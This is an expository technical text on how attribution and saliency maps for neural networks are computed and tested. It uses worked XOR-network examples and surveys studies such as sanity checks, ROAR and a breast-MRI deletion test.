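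Such coincidences happen easily when a logical function has only a few inputs, because an explanation has few cases to match. Photographs or brain scans provide many more cases, which should rule out some rival explanations. But a large network also contains far more circuits, too many for anyone to list. A researcher who finds a circuit that reproduces a large network's behaviour has therefore shown that the circuit is sufficient, but does not know how many others would pass the same test.

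## How importance maps are computed

All the methods in this section start from a trained network, one input and one output number, usually the score of the class that the network chose. They differ in how they measure each feature's part in that number. Some calculate slopes, some change the input and run the network again, and some pass the output back through the layers. The XOR network,

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

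is small enough to calculate most of these scores by hand.

### Gradients

The gradient is the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. In a ReLU network these are the local weights. One backward pass through the layers gives all the slopes at once, so gradient maps take the least computation of any kind, but they require access to the network's weights. Early saliency maps showed the absolute value of each slope, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

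Many maps multiply each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, a method called gradient × input. For the four-pixel classifier, this gives the local map of weight times brightness. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that maps of the slopes show how to change the input to get a different output, while maps of the products are meant to show what each feature contributed.

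Both maps fail when the output is saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one feature, x, that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both maps give x a score of zero, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

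Gradients in deep networks can also vary erratically between nearly identical images, which makes the maps look noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that if the gradients are averaged with their signs, the result is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, so the cleaner map describes a slightly different function from the original network.

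### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces a feature with some fixed value, runs the network again and records the change:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced).

Changing one feature at a time works for any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. It takes one extra run per feature, so a clothing picture from the *Dive into Deep Learning* data takes 784. For larger images, researchers usually slide a grey patch across the picture instead. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the importance was concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large.

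Occlusion also gives redundant features, such as the dog's two ears, a score of zero, because it removes only one thing at a time.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to get past flat regions. The computer moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies it by the change in that feature:

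IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the slopes along a path account for the total change between its ends.

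In practice the computer takes the slope at 20 to 300 points, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the scores don't add up to the change in the output, there were too few points.

Every path gives the same total, but the path affects how it is divided among the features. In the XOR network, the slope for each feature is +1 along the first half of the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and −1 along the second half, so both features score 0. Raising x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, and the opposite order swaps the scores. A straight line treats the two features alike, but it can pass through faded images unlike anything in the training data. Some variants bend the path or start from a blurred image and gradually sharpen it.

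### Shapley values

Shapley values average over all the orders in which the features could be added, as in the kernel example earlier. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S without feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the XOR network at (1, 1), whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Each feature therefore averages (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

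Shapley values often agree with integrated gradients, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at zero until both have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

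The main practical problem is the amount of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Exact shortcuts exist for some models, such as decision trees and the product kernels of Mohammadi and colleagues, but for neural networks researchers mostly use estimates from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

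### Local linear fits

LIME, the method of *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), replaces the network near one input with a simple linear model. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes the procedure for images. The computer divides the picture into patches of connected pixels and makes many copies with random patches removed, filling the gaps with grey or the patch's average colour. It runs the network on every copy and fits a linear model

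g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …,

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) × (network's output for copy z − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity.

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the penalty keeps the number of non-zero scores small. Like occlusion, LIME needs only the network's outputs.

The scores depend heavily on π. The XOR input (1, 1) has four possible copies: the original, the two with one feature missing and the one with both missing. Without a penalty, both features score 0 if all four copies have equal weight. As the weight of the last copy approaches zero, both scores approach −1, the same as for occlusion. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, both features score −1/3, and the linear model outputs 0.22 for the original input, where the network outputs 0. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as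 a drawback of LIME that the linear fit may be very different from the network.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the fitted scores equal to the Shapley values. For a copy with |z| of n features present, and without a penalty, the weight is

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |z|) × |z| × (n − |z|)],

where C(n, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features from n. The weight is infinite for the complete input and for the one with everything missing, so the fit must match both exactly. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

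### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and distributes it backwards. Each unit j divides its share rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × rⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is the activity of unit i times the weight from i to j, and zⱼ is the total input to unit j, including the bias. A common version adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

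At (0.9, 0.8), the XOR network outputs 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3, so the first hidden unit receives a score of 1.7 and the second −1.4. The first passes 0.9 to x₁ and 0.8 to x₂. The second unit's sum is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so it passes −1.4 × 0.9/0.7 = −1.8 to x₁, −1.6 to x₂ and +2 to its bias. The features' totals are −0.9 and −0.8, the same as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every ReLU network under the ε rule, provided ε is negligible. The two totals add up to −1.7, not the output of 0.3, because the remaining 2 went to the bias.

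A related method, DeepLIFT, distributes the change in the output from a baseline among the features. When the XOR input goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first hidden unit's sum and output both rise by 2, a ratio of 1. The second unit's sum also rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1, a ratio of 1/2. Each feature's score is 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0, as with integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good and much faster approximation of integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply the outputs of units together.

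Methods of this kind can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's standard rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. One table by Sarpong and Commey lists DeepLIFT as independent of the network's construction under this rule, and another says this is true only under some conditions. The example shows that it isn't true in general. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same fault in LRP, but the ε rule avoids it in ReLU networks, since gradient × input depends only on the function.

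### Grad-CAM and maps for transformers

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, where each detector k produces a grid of activity Aᵏ showing where in the picture it responded. The computer takes the last convolutional layer, calculates the slope of the class score with respect to every cell, and averages the slopes over each grid to get one weight αₖ per detector. The map is

ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …),

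enlarged to the size of the picture. It is cheap to compute but blurry, because the grid has far fewer cells than the picture has pixels. The ReLU removes evidence against the class, and the values don't add up to the score.

Averaging the slopes can also remove from the map something the network relies on. Suppose one detector has an activity of 1 on both the left and the right, and the class score is its activity on the left minus its activity on the right. The slopes are 1 and −1, so their average is 0 and the map is blank. HiResCAM multiplies slope and activity cell by cell before adding anything up, so it gives the left side 1 and the right side −1.

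Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search ended in April 2025, list Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as the usual methods for making coarse maps for convolutional image networks. They list integrated gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, LRP and DeepLIFT for pixel-level maps. Their main choice for tabular data is TreeSHAP, an exact Shapley method for decision trees.

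The main methods for transformers, the networks behind language models, are attention rollout and a version of LRP. Attention weights determine how much a transformer layer draws on each word when it processes another word. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights with an identity matrix, to account for information that bypasses the attention step, and multiplies the tables from all layers. Attention weights alone are an unreliable guide, since quite different weights can lead to nearly the same output. LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also have versions for text. Sarpong and Commey call computing importance scores for large language models a largely open problem. The same prompt can produce different texts, gradients take a lot of computation, and it is unclear whether the scores should be for word fragments, words or whole passages.

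### The same map for different rules

The table compares the XOR network with the "at least one" network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), using the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | XOR at (1, 1) | XOR at (1, 0) | At least one, at (1, 1) | At least one, at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
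| Shapley values | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

(At (1, 0) the second hidden unit is exactly on the point of switching on, so the gradient is strictly undefined there. The table follows the common convention that the slope of ReLU at zero is 0.)

For XOR at (1, 1), integrated gradients and Shapley values produce the same blank map as they would for a network that always outputs 0. At (1, 0) they give x₂ a score of zero, although switching x₂ on would flip the decision. The "at least one" network gets the same scores at (1, 0), even though switching x₂ on would not change its output. No method in the table can distinguish the two networks at this input.

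No method that gives each feature a single score can fix this. In the XOR network at (1, 1), removing either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1, so each score should be −1. But removing both leaves the output at 0, so the two scores should add up to 0. Occlusion scores match the single removals but not the joint one, and integrated gradients scores match only the joint one. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the network behaves linearly.

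### Agreement on linear classifiers

Nearly all these methods give the same map for a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b with a fixed baseline x′. Replacing feature i with its baseline value lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is the occlusion score. The slope is wᵢ everywhere, so integrated gradients also give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The feature adds the same amount in whatever order the features arrive, so its Shapley value is the same again. In LIME, the output for a copy with some features missing is exactly

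f(x′) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)zᵢ,

so the fit recovers these terms with any weighting, as long as there is no penalty and there are enough copies. For the cat-against-dog classifier with a black baseline, each method therefore gives weight times brightness.

LRP and gradient × input fit the same formula with a baseline of zero. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) note in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that the plain gradient gives only the weights. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) finds that all the methods it covers reduce to the linear case in this way except Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass.

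If two of the additive methods give different results for the same baseline and output, the difference comes from nonlinearity, apart from sampling error. Converting a linear score into a probability is a nonlinear step, so the methods' results can differ for the probability even when they match for the score.

### Baselines and missing features

A baseline is supposed to represent an input with nothing in it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero, such as a black image. For text, they set the numbers that represent each word to zero, which doesn't correspond to any actual word. A low score isn't enough by itself, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that the network scores at zero for "elephant", and a map computed with that baseline would partly reflect the microscope.

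Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. Their objection seems right whenever darkness is informative. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it always scores zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. But an average image is often plain grey, and pixels of that grey then score zero too.

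As with the linear classifier, different baselines can give different maps that are all correct. For XOR at (1, 1), integrated gradients give the map (0, 0) from the baseline (0, 0), the map (0, −1) from the baseline (1, 0), and the map (−1, 0) from the baseline (0, 1). The first map explains why the output is the same as with both features off, and the other two explain why it is lower than with only one feature on.

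Averaging over many baselines avoids choosing one. If the four XOR inputs are equally common and missing features take their values from this data, the Shapley values at (1, 0) are (0.25, 0.25) for XOR and (0.375, −0.125) for the "at least one" network, so the two maps now differ. But the linear function 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ has the same scores and output as XOR at (1, 0), and the same average output. At (0, 1) it outputs 0, while XOR outputs 1. Changing the baseline can therefore distinguish two particular networks, but one score per feature still isn't enough to determine the rule.

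When features are correlated, their Shapley values can depend on how the computer fills in missing features. It can draw values from the whole data set, or only from examples that match the features still present. Suppose that a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and that x₂ is always a copy of x₁. If the computer draws from the whole data set, x₂ gets a Shapley value of zero. If it draws only from matching examples, x₁ and x₂ get equal Shapley values, because knowing either one is enough to know the network's output.

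Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, then mostly approximate it in the first, by assuming that the features are independent. Researchers still disagree about which is right. Sarpong and Commey recount that Janzing and colleagues argue for drawing from the whole data set because the second way confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that drawing from the whole data set tests the model on combinations that never occur. The choice depends on whether the map should be true to the model or true to the data, as distinguished earlier. Drawing from the whole data set suits someone who wants to know what the network's output depends on, even though it creates unrealistic inputs.

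### What the axioms require

Because nobody has a list of correct scores for a large network, researchers often justify a method by axioms, properties that any good map should have. The most common are:

- completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′);
- symmetry: two interchangeable features with the same values and baselines get the same score;
- ignoring unused features (the dummy axiom): a feature that never affects the output gets zero;
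- linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.

Gradient × input and occlusion fail completeness for XOR at (1, 1), where each method's scores add up to −2 but the output does not change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets readers interpret each score as a portion of the change in output.

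Once v(S), the output for each set S of present features, is fixed, only one attribution satisfies all four axioms. Any v that is zero for the empty set is a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 if all the features in some set are present and 0 otherwise. For each of these functions, symmetry and completeness require the features in that set to share the 1 equally, and the dummy axiom gives every other feature zero. By linearity, the attributions for v are the weighted sum of the attributions for these functions. For XOR at (1, 1), written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, each feature gets 1 from its own term and −1 from the product, so the attributions are (0, 0).

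This proof doesn't specify how to choose v, so it can't settle the question of missing features. In the example with the copied feature, using matching examples gives a nonzero score to a feature the network ignores. The scores still satisfy the dummy axiom because the axiom then applies to v, not to the network. Integrated gradients also have a uniqueness result. Among methods that follow a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) discusses further properties, including implementation invariance, which requires the same map for any two networks that compute the same function.

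The axioms require a score of zero for any unused feature, but they also allow a score of zero for a feature the classifier uses. For example, the blank map for XOR at (1, 1) satisfies all four axioms, although XOR depends on both inputs.

### Scores for pairs of features

Interaction methods, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, add a score for each pair of features. In the index's pairwise version, each single feature's score is the effect of switching it on alone, and the pair scores account for the rest. For XOR at (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores 1 and the pair scores −2, the same number as in the earlier test for interactions. The pair score restores the missing term −2x₁x₂. The "at least one" network also scores 1 for each feature but −1 for the pair, so the scores now distinguish the two networks.

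Pair scores still depend on the baseline. At (1, 0), x₂ already has its baseline value, so the pair scores 0 in both networks and the maps are identical again. Interactions among three features are also a problem for pair scores. When all three features of the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) are 1, the index has to divide the output of 1 among the three pairs, giving each 1/3, although no pair can activate the unit by itself.

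The number of scores soon becomes unmanageable. A picture with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number but hides interactions inside a patch. Another method, Integrated Hessians, uses second derivatives along a path to calculate how the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. It requires smooth functions, but a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero except at the boundaries between regions, where they are undefined.

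### How much the maps disagree

Different methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A single method's results can also depend on the baseline it uses. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Sturmfels and colleagues which found that changing the baseline for integrated gradients from a black image to an average image can reverse the signs of most features.

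Ancona and colleagues looked more closely at a network that recognised a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. The integrated-gradients map looks more sensible, since an empty middle is a good sign of a zero. They then set pixels to zero in order of importance. The top pixels from occlusion had the larger effect at first, because they mattered most individually. After about 20 pixels, those from integrated gradients had the larger effect, because they mattered together.

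In contrast, all the methods agreed when applied to a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing to the output regardless of the others.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if they share the same baseline, path and way of removing features. Otherwise it may only reflect those choices. This is sensible, but it makes many disagreements hard to interpret, because some methods have no path and others have no baseline. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that a map is complete. For XOR at (1, 0), gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (1, 0), which doesn't show that switching x₂ on would flip the decision.

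## Testing a map by changing the input or the network

Nobody can check a map of a network that classifies photographs against a table of all its outputs, as they can with the XOR network and its four outputs. Researchers instead change the network and see whether the map changes, or change the input and see whether the output changes.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A trained network's weights and biases hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers destroys that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this to test several kinds of map. They computed a map for a trained network, then randomized its layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each step until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time while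 the others kept their trained weights. They used a large ImageNet classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every layer was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. A map that looks the same whatever the weights are can't show what the network learned. It can't help a programmer find a fault either, because a faulty network and a repaired one would have the same map.

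Such a map can still look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, and found that some looked strikingly similar. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, although the outline comes from the photograph.

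With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, and the absolute values of the scores kept a similar ranking. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. To see how both can happen, suppose the four-pixel image had brightness values of 0, 0, 50 and 100. With the cat-against-dog weights, gradient × input gives scores of 0, 0, 100 and −200. With random weights of 0.5, −1.2, −1.0 and 1.5, it gives 0, 0, −50 and 150. Both nonzero scores change sign, but the absolute values rank the pixels in the same order, partly because a black pixel scores zero with any weights.

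Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks matched the labels of more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only memorise these labels, so they did no better than guessing on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients maps kept the digit's shape, but many of their scores changed sign. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after someone retrained the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, a doctor could learn nothing from it about how scans relate to diagnoses.

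### When similar maps are correct

Maps of a trained and a random network can also be similar because both networks respond to the same part of the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit is blank except for the digit. A random network may therefore respond to the digit, as a trained network should, so both maps could be right.

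They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, each image combined two photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct class was always that of the photograph from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a trained one. It also produced clearly different maps for random and trained networks when the task was to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

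This shows that guided backpropagation does respond to the weights in some tasks. The evidence is mostly example pictures from tasks designed to produce large differences, so it does not establish that guided backpropagation's maps are as informative as gradient maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomized. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how much the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although they had done worse in the randomization test.

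Noise explains part of this conflict. The randomization test often uses the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch and is close to zero if they are uncorrelated. A method that drew a new random picture every time would so score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so gradient maps would change a lot even if the network's behaviour did not.

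Randomizing the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it whatever weights the upper layers have, and a faithful map should give it a score of zero before and after randomization. Strongly active units tend to remain influential too. Suppose a layer has two groups of units of equal size, and the units in one group are at least ten times as active as those in the other. If random weights make the more active group raise the next unit's sum, the chance that the less active group raises it more is at most about 3%.

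Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct because the output had not changed much.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect on a map, not to choose between methods that pass. This seems right. Their arguments about intact lower layers do not apply once every layer is random, so they don't fully defend guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed largely the same even then. But Yona and Greenfeld's point about the choice of task still applies.

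Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two revisions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so researchers don't need to measure how similar the maps are. The original procedure remains in use, and its results still depend on how researchers compare the maps. For example, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomizing the final layer of an image network lowered the rank correlation between maps more steeply than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

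### Deletion and insertion curves

Other tests change the input and leave the network as it is. A deletion curve shows the network's output as features are replaced with a blank value one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. If the map correctly identifies what the output depends on, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with a blank input and restores the features with the highest scores first, so a large area is better.

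For the four-pixel image, blackening the pixels one at a time, from the largest contribution to "dog" to the smallest, changes the total from 534.7 to 118.9, 46.1, −1.9 and 2.1. The average of the five totals is 140. The opposite order gives 534.7, 538.7, 490.7, 417.9 and 2.1, with an average of 397. The first order scores better because its average is lower.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, not on their sizes. It also covers only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n features, or 785 subsets for a picture with 784 pixels. A map that passes could still be wrong about the other subsets.

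A more serious problem is that a photograph covered in blank pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because the image is strange rather than because it has lost information the network needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly got only 0.5% right after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way got 63.5% right. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network could not use it.

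### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The computer makes a map for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of the pixels, starting with those with the highest scores. A new network with the same design then trains on the altered images from scratch. If the map found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, data set and share of removed pixels, and compared the methods with a random choice of pixels and an edge filter. These are the average test accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels:

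| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
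| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Hooker and colleagues report that all three basic methods did worse than random for every share of pixels they removed, but in their own figures, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when they removed only 10%. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, was mostly no better than a single gradient map.

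Some of the poor results come from ranking pixels by signed scores. This puts pixels with large negative scores last, so they stay in the image even though the output may depend on them heavily. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods before ranking, the results became slightly better than random. The worse-than-random results therefore don't mean that the maps contain no information about the network.

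A common objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the left ear, and a faithful map highlights that ear. A new network trained on the same photographs with the left ear removed can learn to use the right one. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that redundant features are a problem. They reply that if accuracy does drop, the removed features were very likely informative for the original network too. They also expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone, which would reveal the redundancy.

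Hooker and colleagues illustrate this objection with artificial data that has 16 features, only four of which contain information about the class. They tested the "worst possible" ranking, which puts the other 12 first. Removing those 12 features without retraining quickly reduced a linear classifier's accuracy. When they retrained the classifier, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They take this as proof that retraining is necessary.

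But in their formula, all 16 features also contain a shared distractor, so the 12 uninformative features are suppressors, like x₂ in the heartbeat example. Removing them does damage the original classifier, so the test without retraining correctly showed what that classifier's output depends on. The new classifier doesn't need them because it can cancel the distractor using the four informative features alone. So ROAR comes closer to testing whether a map is true to the data than whether it is true to the model. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a data set.

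### The shape of the removed area

Removing pixels can also add information. If a map highlights a cat precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, and a network retrained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues. In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed a modified test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), to reduce this problem. It fills the gaps with values that keep the altered image closer to real ones, so the shape of the hole reveals less information.

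Another problem, which ROAD does not solve, is that removing one large area lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds. A retrained network still got 62.0% right when they chose the pixels at random, but only 5.3% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total size. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is an excellent importance map, even though neither choice used any information about a network.

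Song and colleagues then blurred real importance maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Another filter, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby, improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76. For unprocessed maps, the blurriness of the removed area accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the data set and the share of pixels removed.

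They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR result while losing all its information about the network. Suppose there are two features, each randomly 0 or 1, and the class is the value of the first. If a map ranks the second feature higher, removing that feature leaves a retrained classifier with perfect accuracy. If a program then converts every map into the same one, which ranks the first feature higher, removing that feature reduces the retrained classifier to guessing. This is the best possible ROAR result, even though the new map is the same for every network.

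The preference for large areas may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for small colour photographs. Removing up to 70% of the pixels, chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, did not reduce accuracy after retraining, while Grad-CAM's smoother maps identified pixels that did matter. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its performance to about Grad-CAM's level. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the scores.

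### Seven methods on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed how much the details of a deletion test matter in medicine. They trained a transformer to sort MRI scans of single breasts into three classes: no lesion, benign lesion and malignant lesion. The data set had 1,022 samples, 116 of them for testing. They made maps with seven methods and removed patches in steps of 5%, recording the network's confidence after each step.

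They compared four ways of removing a patch. Two filled it with black or white values outside the range of any test scan. The third used the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the brightness values unchanged and stopped the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the importance-map methods and for removing patches in random order. A lower area is better. Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout combine attention weights with the slopes of the class score.

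| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All four maps were clearly better than a random order with attention masking, but with black patches they were only about as good as random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The figures for black patches are close to 1/3, the average confidence of a guess among three classes, so the black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. A researcher who tried only black patches might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

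Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement. The two best methods do swap places, but the differences between them are at most 0.010 and well within the margins of error. The contrast with the random order is much stronger evidence. (The paper's tables also give two different results, 0.412 and 0.445, for a further method, GMAR, in what appears to be the same test.)

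HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with every replacement, even though it avoids the averaging that can erase relevant areas from a Grad-CAM map. The Grad-CAM map of a malignant lesion was more diffuse than the other maps, so a bias toward blurred maps may have affected this result too. Poolpol and colleagues did not test whether it did.

The choice of curve mattered less. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied on the full deletion curve. Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of deletion steps, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion.

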